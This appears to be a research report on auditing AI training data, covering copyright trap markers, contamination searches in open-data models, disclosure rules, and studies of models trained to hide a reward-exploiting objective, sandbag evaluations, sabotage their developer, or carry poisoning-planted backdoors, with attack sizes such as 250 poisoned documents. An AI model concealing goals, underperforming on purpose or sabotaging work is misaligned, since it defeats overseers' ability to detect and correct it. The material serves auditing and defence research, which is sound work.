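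Owners can also plant markers, which are invented passages that exist nowhere else. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, put markers into books and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights from scratch. Existing methods could not detect that the model had trained on the books themselves. Long markers that appeared many times were detectable with an AUC of 0.75. One marker therefore gives fairly weak evidence, but an owner could plant several.

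Markers work best when repeated many times, but developers routinely remove duplicate text. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" markers meant to survive this step. It argues that current quality filters are unlikely to remove them, but leaves a full test to future work. Markers can also make a text harder to read. A web publisher can hide them from human readers while leaving them visible to a crawler, but this is less useful for files delivered under a licence, which the buyer can inspect. A developer that knows about the markers may be able to remove them.

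Despite these weaknesses, an auditor could use markers to test whether a model was trained on an archive without reading the archive. Suppose a company writes 100 similar markers before selling its emails, picks one at random, and plants copies of it throughout the archive. It then gives all 100 markers to an auditor, who calculates the probability the model assigns to each one. If the model had not been trained on the archive, the planted marker would have only a one-in-100 chance of being the most probable. The ordering test for benchmarks uses the same reasoning and also requires token probabilities.

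A seller with several customers could use a different marker for each. If a marker from Google's copy turned up in another company's model, the seller would have reason to ask how it got there. A newspaper could put a marker only in its licensed files, not on its website, which would help it distinguish licensed text from scraped text.

A successful marker test shows that a developer trained on the archive, but it does not measure how much of the archive the model memorized, because the marker appears in the data many times and an ordinary email may appear only once. A negative result is hard to interpret, because the developer may have filtered out the markers and kept everything else. Buyers may refuse to pay for files with invented passages, particularly if they are buying the records for their accuracy. The owner also has to plant the markers before delivery, so the test does not work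 on archives that developers already have.

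## Does access to training data change what behavioural audits find?

A behavioural audit examines what a model does, such as whether it flatters users or secretly works against them, rather than what text it has stored. The successful auditors in the hidden-objective experiment mentioned earlier had both the training data and the model's weights, so the experiment can't show how much the data helped. Other evidence suggests that searching the data helps explain a behaviour an auditor has already noticed. Reading a random sample of the data is much less likely to uncover a rare problem that nobody suspects.

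### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams of researchers to find out what it was. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning in place of human raters. These flaws mean that an answer can score well without being any better for the user.

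Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model and describe its training in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained it on invented documents about roughly 50 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that end with a film recommendation. They then trained it to act on most of these biases, and later to conceal this when questioned. The rebuilt model also exploited five biases it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general aim rather than a list of habits.

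*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues note that the team that failed was the one with only API access. No team had only the weights or only the data.

Some evidence suggests that the data helped. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that replayed the game. A single agent solved it 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools, which analyse the model's internal activations, and a search of the training data by meaning were key to winning. Agents suit this kind of comparison better than researchers, who can't play again with different tools once they know the answer. But Anthropic also used the game to develop the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

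The game may also exaggerate the value of the data, because the documents described the biases explicitly. An auditor who noticed an irrelevant film recommendation could search for the topic and find text explaining that reward models score such recommendations highly. If a model had learned the same habit from a faulty grader during reinforcement learning, there might be no such text, and the auditor would have to look through the model's past attempts and their scores.

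A black-box team might also have won with a different method. In the original game, asking the model to complete a third-person description of an assistant's strange behaviour produced information about the biases in 11.4% of samples, so an auditor could expect five or six useful answers from 50 attempts. The method almost never worked on the rebuilt model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues published the rebuilt model with its training data, so other researchers could now compare auditors who have only the weights with auditors who have only the data.

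### What auditors find without the data

AuditBench tests auditing tools on 56 models, which have 14 hidden behaviours between them. An AI agent investigates a model, makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had another model write many opening lines, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. This raised the success rate to 58%, and no white-box tool did as well.

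One of the behaviours was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When it had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training examples. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies and found the bias. A black-box test can therefore reveal something about private training data if the auditor can control the raw text that the model continues.

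None of the 13 tool configurations in AuditBench included a search of the training data, so the results can't show whether one would have worked better. Among models that learned their behaviour from documents, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easier version and lowered it slightly in the harder one. This makes it a little more likely that access to the data helped the human teams succeed in the hidden-objective game, although skilled researchers may learn more from the weights than AuditBench's agent did.

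Auditors with the weights but no training data did badly in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute (Taylor, Black et al., 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). They were given five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. After 160 person-hours with black-box and white-box methods, they had classified only one model correctly and had wrongly identified all three normal models as underperforming. When they could also train the models further, they classified two correctly. The fine-tuning data would probably have exposed the underperforming models, because another team had trained them to underperform. If a model learned to underperform by accident, its training data might not contain such obvious evidence.

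### Why a random sample misses rare documents

A few hundred documents can change how a model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents to the training data. Adding 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor, but adding 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

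The main backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied only made models produce gibberish, and further training on clean text weakened a similar one. They did not test whether backdoors survive post-training, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that backdoors from pre-training could survive clean post-training. A behavioural test usually misses a backdoor unless it includes the trigger, so the training data is an obvious place to look.

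Suppose a training set of one billion documents contains 250 harmful ones, and the developer gives an auditor a random sample of one million. Each harmful document has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%.

The auditor would need to sample about 12 million documents for a 95% chance of including at least one harmful one, and only about three of them would be harmful. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take a person more than 16 years of full-time work. Software is much faster, but it would still have to recognise the harmful documents.

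A search of the full dataset would find all 250 documents if the auditor knew the trigger, but it would reveal little if the auditor had no idea what to look for. Behavioural tests can supply a search term, such as an odd phrase that keeps appearing in the model's answers, so the two methods work best together.

Random samples are much better at finding common problems than rare ones. If 1% of the training documents had the same fault, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty document.

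Sampling also works better when the auditor knows which documents came from which source. If all 250 harmful documents were in one purchased archive of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 from that archive would have a 92% chance of containing at least one. A sample of the same size from the full billion documents would almost certainly contain none. An auditor who gets samples should ask for a separate one from each purchased or commissioned dataset. Commissioned data deserves particular attention because Souly and colleagues warn that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who produce fine-tuning data.

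### Training data that looks harmless

Even an auditor who reads every document can miss the cause of a behaviour. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from data that appears unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only the numbers from its output and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often than it had before fine-tuning.

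Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They found it when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 13% when there was none. The rate before training was 8.9%. An auditor who tested this student without the right system prompt would see almost nothing unusual.

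It is unclear how much this matters for frontier models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models that they fine-tuned through the company's API, but OpenAI does not publish how that fine-tuning works. If developers train all the weights, the original effect may not occur.

A deliberate variant appears to be more robust. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that it passes between unrelated models and that none of the 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped it, even those designed with full knowledge of the attack. Audits of the finished model sometimes detected that something was wrong. Unlike the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied, the variant depended on the share of affected examples rather than their number, so a few in a very large dataset would probably have little effect.

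Standard quality filters also offer little protection against more ordinary attacks. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran published sets of poisoned text and clean versions of the same text through filters that developers use to clean training data. The shares of poisoned and clean text removed never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. An auditor therefore can't take a developer's statement that it filtered its data for quality as evidence that the data contains nothing harmful.

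When training data looks harmless, an auditor may learn more from its origin than from its content. A list of numbers would not concern an auditor unless a record showed that a model instructed to love cats had written it. Full access to the data may not include such a record.

### How data attribution works and what it costs

Data attribution means tracing a behaviour to the training examples that caused it. Suppose a model trained on an airline's records generates an answer that allows mechanics to skip a second signature when a flight is late. An auditor would want to know whether the answer came from a manual or a few careless emails, or had no basis in the records.

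A phrase search can suggest possible sources, but testing directly whether they caused the answer requires retraining the model without them. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model cost $2.75 million to train, so retraining it ten times, each time without a different group of documents, would cost $27.5 million. A frontier model would cost far more. Retraining can also miss a real cause, because a model that learned the same bad practice from two emails might still follow it after only one is removed.

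Approximate methods avoid retraining. They estimate how much more likely an answer y would become if a document x counted slightly more in training:

influence(x, y) ≈ g(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x)

Here g(x) is the gradient for the document, the direction of weight change that makes the document more probable, and g(y) is the gradient for the answer. The matrix H describes how changes to different weights combine to affect the training error. A large positive result suggests that training on the document made the answer more likely.

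The matrix H has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to use a simplified version. Calculating a separate gradient for every document also takes roughly as much computing as training on the whole dataset once. An auditor can reduce this computation by first searching for a few thousand likely documents, but the search may miss the relevant one.

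Training-data attribution needs both the model's weights and the training documents. An auditor with only the weights has no documents to compare, and one with only the documents can do little more than search them. The two kinds of access may therefore be more useful together than separately. The technique is still immature. *AI Integrity* (2026), which discusses defences against backdoors and secret loyalties, treats attribution as part of data auditing, a field it calls "significantly underdeveloped".

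### Trading model access for more queries

Auditors can sometimes make up for limited access to a model by testing it more. Goyal and colleagues measured this trade-off in November 2026 by varying how much of the model the auditor could see, how much "data" the auditor had, and how large a program the auditor used to analyse the results. By "data" they mean queries to the model and its responses, not training data.

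| Audit task | Effect of more queries | Effect of more model access |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how differently a model treats two groups | Reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the analysis program was large enough | Reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detecting that a developer has reported a false response | Helped up to about 100 queries per model, but only if the auditor could see more than the final prediction | Raised the average AUC from 0.50 to about 0.69 |
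| Detecting lies by a language model | Raised the AUC by about 0.17 without access to internal activations and 0.06 with it | Raised the AUC by 0.13 with the first layer of activations and by very little after that |

The first two tasks used small classifiers, and the third used four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. In the lie-detection task, 3,000 transcripts without internal activations gave an average AUC of 0.90. With one layer of activations, 100 transcripts were enough for 0.92. If a developer refuses access to activations, an auditor could therefore recover much of the lost accuracy by collecting many more transcripts.

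These detectors may not work on behaviour they weren't trained on. With the most queries and full access, the average AUC was 0.99 for the type of lie each detector was trained on, but 0.67 for other types. An auditor looking for an unknown problem can't rely on the higher figure.

The study's finding that "data" matters for fairness audits is not evidence for opening training data, because its framework does not yet include training data. Goyal and colleagues suggest adding it in future work.

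### Assessing the whole training run

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that auditors should examine how developers train a model as well as the finished product. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) says tests of the final model could miss this if the model misbehaves only when it can get away with it and auditors can't follow its reasoning. Earlier versions might reveal the problem before the model learns to hide it. The proposal has three parts:

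- **Checkpoint evaluations** test versions of the model saved during training. Evaluators don't need to see any training data.
- **Data inspections** examine example answers, reinforcement-learning environments, and records of the model's attempts.
- **Process reviews** examine what the developer noticed during training and how it responded.

Apollo gives two reasons for inspecting the data. A test can show that a model deceives its graders in an artificial scenario, but only the training records can show whether the developer repeatedly rewarded it for doing so. The records could also help identify the cause. A developer can remove one bad dataset fairly easily, but a pressure that comes from hundreds of environments is much harder to fix.

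Access to the training data alone may give auditors a false sense of security. Suppose a developer sees alarming statements in a model's reasoning and adds examples of more acceptable reasoning to the training data. Doing this repeatedly may teach the model to hide the problem. An auditor who saw only the added examples might think they were harmless. A review of the development process would show why the developer added them.

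Apollo's proposal covers post-training, so the private material involved is mostly commissioned answers and environments rather than newspaper archives. Developers guard this material closely. Apollo thinks developers can protect bulk data by keeping it on their own machines, but this wouldn't protect short facts, such as where a developer gets its environments, because evaluators would remember them.

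The case for these assessments is still largely theoretical. Apollo says that it is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen scheming emerge outside experiments. Apollo also plans to carry out these assessments, so it has an interest in them becoming standard.

Testing the finished model is enough to catch some serious problems. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model. Using the results, a human auditor correctly identified all five models within two hours, without inspecting their training data.

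This was a relatively easy test, because the saboteurs had no training in hiding their behaviour and sometimes stated their intentions openly. Even so, the automated agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three. The auditor caught the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts. The auditor was also an expert who worked at Anthropic, so the result does not show what an independent auditor would find.

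Private material can also help auditors design better tests. Charnock and colleagues note that information about a model can help evaluators find blind spots. If a developer disclosed that it had trained a model on an airline's maintenance records, an auditor would know to test it on maintenance tasks. However, more realistic tests don't always change the result. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an auditing agent real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The agent's tests became much harder to distinguish from real use (their realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%), but the rate at which the audited models cheated did not change significantly.

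Apollo suggests starting with a small pilot. A developer would pick two versions of a model that are close together in training but behave very differently, and share only the data used between them. The evaluators could write down their explanation for the change before they see the data, then revise it. Comparing the two explanations would show directly what the evaluators learned from the training data.

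## Can models with public training data stand in for closed ones?

Open-data models let researchers study how a problem arises and try out audit methods on cases where they can check the answer. Researchers can't use them to measure how common the problem is in a closed model, because its developer may have used different material, in larger amounts and at other stages of training. For example, a researcher can use Olmo 3 to show that training on reworded test questions raises scores, but someone has to search OpenAI's data to find out how many reworded questions GPT-6 Astra learned from.

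### Three meanings of replication

Replication can mean rerunning the same training, rebuilding a similar dataset, or checking a published claim by other means. Private data is a much bigger obstacle to rerunning the training than to checking a claim.

Rerunning training requires the same data in the same order, along with the code and settings. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental language models trained on Olmo 3's public corpus, provides all of this. It includes 386 saved training states, mostly 40 billion tokens apart, and code that regenerates the data behind any training step. If a model's behaviour changed between two states, a researcher could list every document it was trained on in between, or restart from the earlier state and leave out some of those documents. Apollo Research's proposed pilot would make a similar comparison inside a closed developer. Outsiders can't do this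 with private data unless the developer shares the data or runs the training for them.

Rebuilding is still possible where a substitute exists for the private part. Soofi S is a German-English model from a government-funded German consortium. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) give the size of every dataset they used and how many times they repeated it. They can't redistribute one of these datasets, Genios, a commercial archive of 193 million articles from 916 German newspapers and trade publications. Genios makes up 1.3% of the main pre-training mix, so they say others can rebuild about 99% of the data.

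This is enough to study how the model learned mathematics, but not to study licensed news, because all of the licensed news is in the missing part. The 1.3% amounts to about 300 billion tokens, while the archive has only 57.6 billion words, so the mix must repeat many articles, which makes memorization more likely. A researcher could substitute other German newspapers and get a broadly similar model, but couldn't use it to find out which Genios articles Soofi S had memorized. Spirit Airlines' emails have no obvious substitute.

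Testers can often check a claim about a model without seeing its training data. If a developer says its model is good at mathematics, a tester can write new problems for it to solve. Private data becomes an obstacle when the claim is about the data itself, such as that the developer removed hazardous biology papers.

### What the open-data models publish

The label "open data" covers different amounts of disclosure. In *Assessing data transparency*, Blankvoort (2026) distinguishes between disclosing a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method and the full dataset, and considers the filtering method the most relevant to replication. The European Open Source AI Index, which published Blankvoort's guide, accepts any of the four as disclosure, so a model may count as open there even if nobody can download its data.

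The models below go further than that. Apertus comes from Swiss public research institutions. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) say they used only openly available data and applied websites' opt-outs retroactively, so if a site opts out today, its data is also removed from their copies of older crawls. SmolLM3 comes from the AI company Hugging Face, and Instella-MoE was trained on hardware from the chip maker AMD.

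| Model | Size | What its developers publish about training |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion weights | The data used at each stage, the larger pools it came from, saved versions, code and logs |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | 3 billion | The mixture of public datasets, settings and code |
| Soofi S (2026) | 32 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for each token | Token counts for every source and scripts to rebuild the mix, but not the Genios text |
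| Instella-MoE (2026) | 16 billion, of which 2.8 billion are active | Saved versions from every major stage, data mixtures, settings and code |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | 8 and 70 billion | Versioned lists of downloadable datasets, its own post-training data, saved versions and code |

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has not released a larger Olmo model since Olmo 3. In March, it released Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion weights that needed about half as much training text to match Olmo 3's score on MMLU (Ai2, 2026).

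The best open-data models come fairly close to open-weight models of the same size. Ettinger and colleagues report that the updated Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 70.9% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. Olmo did worse on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, scoring 57.5% to Qwen's 67.3%. Droste and colleagues report that Soofi S averaged 77.3 on their English tests, compared with 75.8 for Olmo 3 and 81.3 for a newer Qwen model.

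The distance to the frontier is much greater, though these teams mostly don't measure it, because they compare their models with others of similar size. Training compute gives a rough idea. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens and by six. For the largest Apertus model, with 70 billion weights and about 17 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations.

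For the larger Olmo 3 model, the result is about 10²⁴. Both results are below 10²⁵, the threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) uses the same threshold as one of its two tests for a frontier model.

### What searching the data uncovered

Researchers have already used open data to find problems that other checks missed. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its earlier training data for reworded test questions. For each question, they took the training texts closest in meaning and had a language model judge whether each text set the same task.

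They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from the programming contest site CodeForces. The reinforcement-learning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. Identifying these copies required no judgement about meaning. The Olmo team has since corrected the data.

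The MBPP result shows that the benchmark's exercises are commonplace, not that anyone copied the test. For example, one exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the matching training text was a different function that does the same thing. Almost any large collection of code would contain one. Even without copying, a high score may be weak evidence of how well a model handles unfamiliar problems.

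Spiesberger and colleagues also took the matches they had confirmed and ran them through the filters that closed developers have publicly described. Anthropic's method for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.78% of the CodeForces matches and 0.04% of the MBPP matches. OpenAI's method for GPT-4 removed 6.5% and 0.3%. Together, all the methods they tried removed 11% and 0.6%. Open data works well as a stand-in here because the experiment tests the filter, not the developer's data. However, the developers may have better filters that they haven't described.

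Soofi S's developers published a dataset of paraphrased practice questions from 25 tests. Shortly after the release, outsiders examining the dataset found that it also contained paraphrased questions from GPQA itself, in English and German. GPQA has no practice questions, and its only file is labeled "train" by default, so the developers' software treated the test as training material. A wider check revealed the same mistake with three other tests.

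Droste and colleagues had monitored the model's scores during training and saw nothing odd. Its score on the hardest part of GPQA rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, much like its scores on other tests. They have since withdrawn their GPQA results and corrected the dataset. A closed developer could make the same mistake with questions bought from a supplier, and no outsider could inspect them.

### What public data leaves out

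Licensed archives are almost entirely missing from these models. Apertus excludes them on principle, and Soofi S has one that outsiders can't read. User conversations are missing too, apart from public collections whose contributors generally agreed to share their chats. People who expect strangers to read their chats probably leave out confidential material, such as an employer's contract.

Commissioned expert work is expensive, so open teams often use text generated by other models instead. Olmo 3 learned step-by-step reasoning partly from synthetic examples, and large parts of the Soofi S mix are synthetic or machine-translated. Errors in such data may differ from those made by specialists working for Mercor, such as mistakes caused by fatigue, so an audit method that finds one kind could miss the other.

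Models with public training data may differ most from closed ones in reinforcement learning. All of Olmo 3's post-training, including repeated trial runs, took about nine of its 56 days of training. Its reinforcement learning covered mathematics, programming, instruction-following and general chat. Frontier developers also buy clones of office software and other elaborate training environments. If a model learned to cheat because one of these environments had a faulty grader, auditors would find nothing resembling the cause in Olmo 3's data.

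Olmo 3 can still help researchers study the basic effects of reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues removed overlaps between the reinforcement-learning data and the earlier training data, then released a version trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. When a score rises in such an experiment, researchers can be more confident that the gain doesn't come just from memorized answers.

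### Do the findings carry over?

The best of the few direct tests comes from Spiesberger and colleagues, who added reworded questions from MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, to fine-tuning data at a rate of about four in 10,000, which they had estimated from Olmo 3's training data. Olmo 3's accuracy on other MuSR questions, which it had not seen in any form, rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. The same happened with Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, which have public weights but secret training data. In each case, the clean and contaminated versions started from the same model, so earlier training could not explain the difference.

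This is good evidence that the effect isn't specific to Olmo 3. It doesn't show that the effect inflated any published MuSR score, because the search of Olmo 3's data found nothing resembling MuSR questions. The models are also small, and the researchers added the questions during a short round of fine-tuning rather than pre-training.

Audit methods have carried over less well between open and closed models. The black-box contamination test by Lau and colleagues worked well on open models but revealed little about five commercial ones. In the hidden-objective game, asking for a third-person description of the assistant sometimes worked on Anthropic's original model but almost never on the open copy. The copy had the same kind of training and the same objective, so auditors can misjudge which methods will work even when they test them on a close imitation.

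Rates measured on one model are the findings least likely to apply to another. Even among open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized far more of some books than most other models had, so a memorization rate measured on Olmo 3 is a poor estimate of GPT-6 Astra's rate.

A closed developer could settle some of this by running the same search on its own data and publishing the counts. Spiesberger and colleagues have released their code, and processing their 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight processors. That would cost less than $800 at the hourly rate of $2 per processor that Ettinger and colleagues assume. Covering all the pre-training data could cost up to 100 times as much, and judging the matches would add to that, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

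### Why most published claims can't be checked

Even when outsiders don't need the training data, they often can't check what a developer says. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, ICML 2026) examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, could be verified directly from the information released with them. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the evaluation's material or conditions.

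Suppose a developer says that its model refuses 94% of harmful requests. According to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, to check this claim a reader would need the requests, the scoring rules, the instructions for whoever judged the answers, and the exact model version. Developers typically withhold the requests and leave out the instructions. A few pages of documentation and controlled access to the requests would help the reader more than publishing the training data, as Olmo's developer does, which would not help at all.

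The 21% figure is rough because the study is a proof of concept with a small sample. The measure is also strict, since a claim can fail it even when a tester with access to the model could write new requests and get a good idea of whether the claim is true. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule used a different scale to rate 412 claims from model cards (short documents describing a model) and public test reports. He rated 38.1% of all the claims and 26.3% of the safety claims as well supported.

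### The shrinking public web

Rebuilding a dataset becomes harder as more websites restrict crawlers. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where training data comes from, audited 14,000 web domains used in three public training corpora, and *terms.txt* (2026) summarises the results. In April 2023, hardly any sites restricted AI crawlers in robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers what they may fetch. A year later, such restrictions covered more than 5% of the tokens in the corpora and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained domains. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, one of the three corpora.

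These figures are more than two years old, and later counts measure sites rather than tokens. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 9.5% of the websites it examined blocked Common Crawl's crawler. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026. The share with an opt-out from AI training ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. Most of the Czech opt-outs were default settings of e-commerce platforms or hosting companies, so the site owners didn't necessarily choose them.

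Lawenda's figures are lower partly because most sites on the lists are small and because the lists came from Common Crawl, which omits sites that block its crawler. A comparison with Slovakia's full domain register showed the list missed about a third of that country's opt-outs. Researchers who use Common Crawl to measure how fast the web is closing will therefore underestimate the rate.

The losses are also uneven. Lawenda cites a study in which 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. An open-data team that respects these blocks loses a larger share of reputable news than of misinformation, while a closed developer can pay for access to the reputable sites. Open and closed training data are therefore likely to become less alike, which would make open models worse stand-ins for closed ones.

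Private deals contribute to this. *Web Crawler Restrictions* describes news outlets that block the popular AI crawlers, except the one run by a company with a licence. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) blame technology firms for locking up data through exclusive agreements. But a publisher with several non-exclusive deals has much the same reason to block everyone who hasn't paid.

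A new opt-out might do less damage to research than blocking crawlers does. Alissa Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans in late October to support a shared signal for opting out of AI training. If sites used the signal instead of blocking crawlers, public archives could keep collecting their pages, though open-data developers who respect the signal still couldn't train on them.

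Platforms that sell data to AI developers also give some academics access, but on much narrower terms. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) compares researchers' access to Reddit, X, TikTok and Meta up to December 2024. Reddit, which licenses posts to OpenAI and Google, had a programme for researchers at recognised institutions. It limited the number of requests and reportedly access to older posts. About 34% of the applications with a publicly known outcome succeeded, although this sample is small and unrepresentative. X closed its academic programme in 2023 and charged up to $5,000 a month for a million posts. Meta charged nothing but required approval.

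Reddit's limits on older posts may be a bigger obstacle for auditors than its prices. A researcher who wants to rebuild what OpenAI received needs years of past discussions, including posts that users may have since deleted. Burnat and Davidson estimate that a typical project would pay about $12,000 a year for 50 million requests, but they also list a free allowance of 100 requests a minute, which adds up to slightly more than 50 million a year.

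## What dataset documentation and disclosure laws reveal

Outsiders who can't get a developer's training data, or a good substitute for it, have to rely on the developer's own description. The EU and California now require developers to publish one. Auditors can learn something about public data from these descriptions but very little about private deals, and most developers have not named the archives they license.

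### Voluntary documentation

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, a set of answers to standard questions about the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, suitable uses, distribution and maintenance. Google researchers later developed data cards, which summarise similar information for readers with different levels of expertise. In 2024, the industry group MLCommons released Croissant, a format that makes such information readable by software. A program could use it to search a large collection for datasets whose licences forbid commercial use.

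Documentation formats such as datasheets work best for datasets that people share. Anyone who downloads a public dataset can compare it with its datasheet and report mistakes. If a company writes a datasheet for an archive it sells in confidence, only the buyer can do this.

Documentation is patchy even for published models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* cites an analysis finding that only 44.2% of models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had a model card.

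The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers on how much they disclose. According to Shen and colleagues, ten of its indicators concern data, including its size, composition, processing and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The average overall score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. That edition also changed the indicators and added companies, so the lower average does not necessarily mean that individual companies became more secretive. Shen and colleagues say that the index makes developers easy to compare, but that it is unclear what each indicator is supposed to achieve in practice, such as better protection of privacy or copyright.

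### A datasheet for a confidential archive

Suppose the regional newspaper licenses its 10,000 unpublished interviews to a developer, and the contract keeps the newspaper's name, the terms and the contents confidential. A short datasheet might look like this (the answers are invented for this example).

| Question | Answer | Who knows | Could the developer publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created the data, and why? | A regional newspaper, for its reporting | Both | No, because the name is confidential |
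| What does it contain? | 10,000 interview transcripts | Both | Perhaps in general terms, such as "interviews" |
| Did the interviewees agree to this use? | They agreed to a news interview, and nobody mentioned AI | The newspaper | Only if the newspaper provides the answer and allows it |
| What did the newspaper remove before delivery? | The names of anonymous sources | The newspaper | Only if the newspaper provides the answer and allows it |
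| What did the developer remove or change? | Duplicates and telephone numbers | The developer | Probably, unless it considers this a trade secret |
| Does it contain questions from public tests? | A word-for-word search found none | The developer, or the newspaper if it searches its own copy | Probably |
| Which training stages used it? | Pre-training, with two passes over the data | The developer | Probably, unless it considers this a trade secret |
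| Can anyone else license it? | Yes | Both | No, because the terms are confidential |

The contract mainly stops the developer from disclosing details about the newspaper and the deal. Most of the information an auditor would want for a contamination or memorization test comes from the developer's own work, such as its search for test questions in the training data and the number of training passes it made over the text. The developer could publish this without naming the newspaper. If it refuses, the confidentiality agreement is probably not the main reason.

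Questions about consent are different, because the developer may never have known the answers. If the newspaper closes and its reporters move on, there may be nobody left who can answer them. A buyer of a failed company's records should ask these questions before the sale, while the company still has staff who know how it collected the material.

### Is licensed data better documented?

Supporters of licensing expect it to leave better records than scraping does. The list of questions in a datasheet partly supports this, because a newspaper that licenses its archive can answer some that nobody could answer about an anonymous web page. But these records are private, and the developer may be less free to describe a confidential archive than a public one.

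The Soofi S team published the size of the licensed Genios archive and how often they repeated it in training, which shows that a developer can describe a licensed archive without sharing its text. OpenAI and Anthropic publish no such details for their licensed archives, though their contracts may forbid them from doing so.

Public data is not always well documented either, as the gaps in datasets' licence information described earlier show. Licensing seems to give buyers and sellers better records, but there is little evidence that it gives the public better documentation.

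Another option is certification, in which an outside body checks a dataset and publishes only its verdict. Matulionyte's *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* examines certification along with publishing datasets and publishing summaries. She argues that each approach may suit only some datasets, because each involves trade-offs between effectiveness, cost, privacy and trade secrets.

### What the EU summary requires

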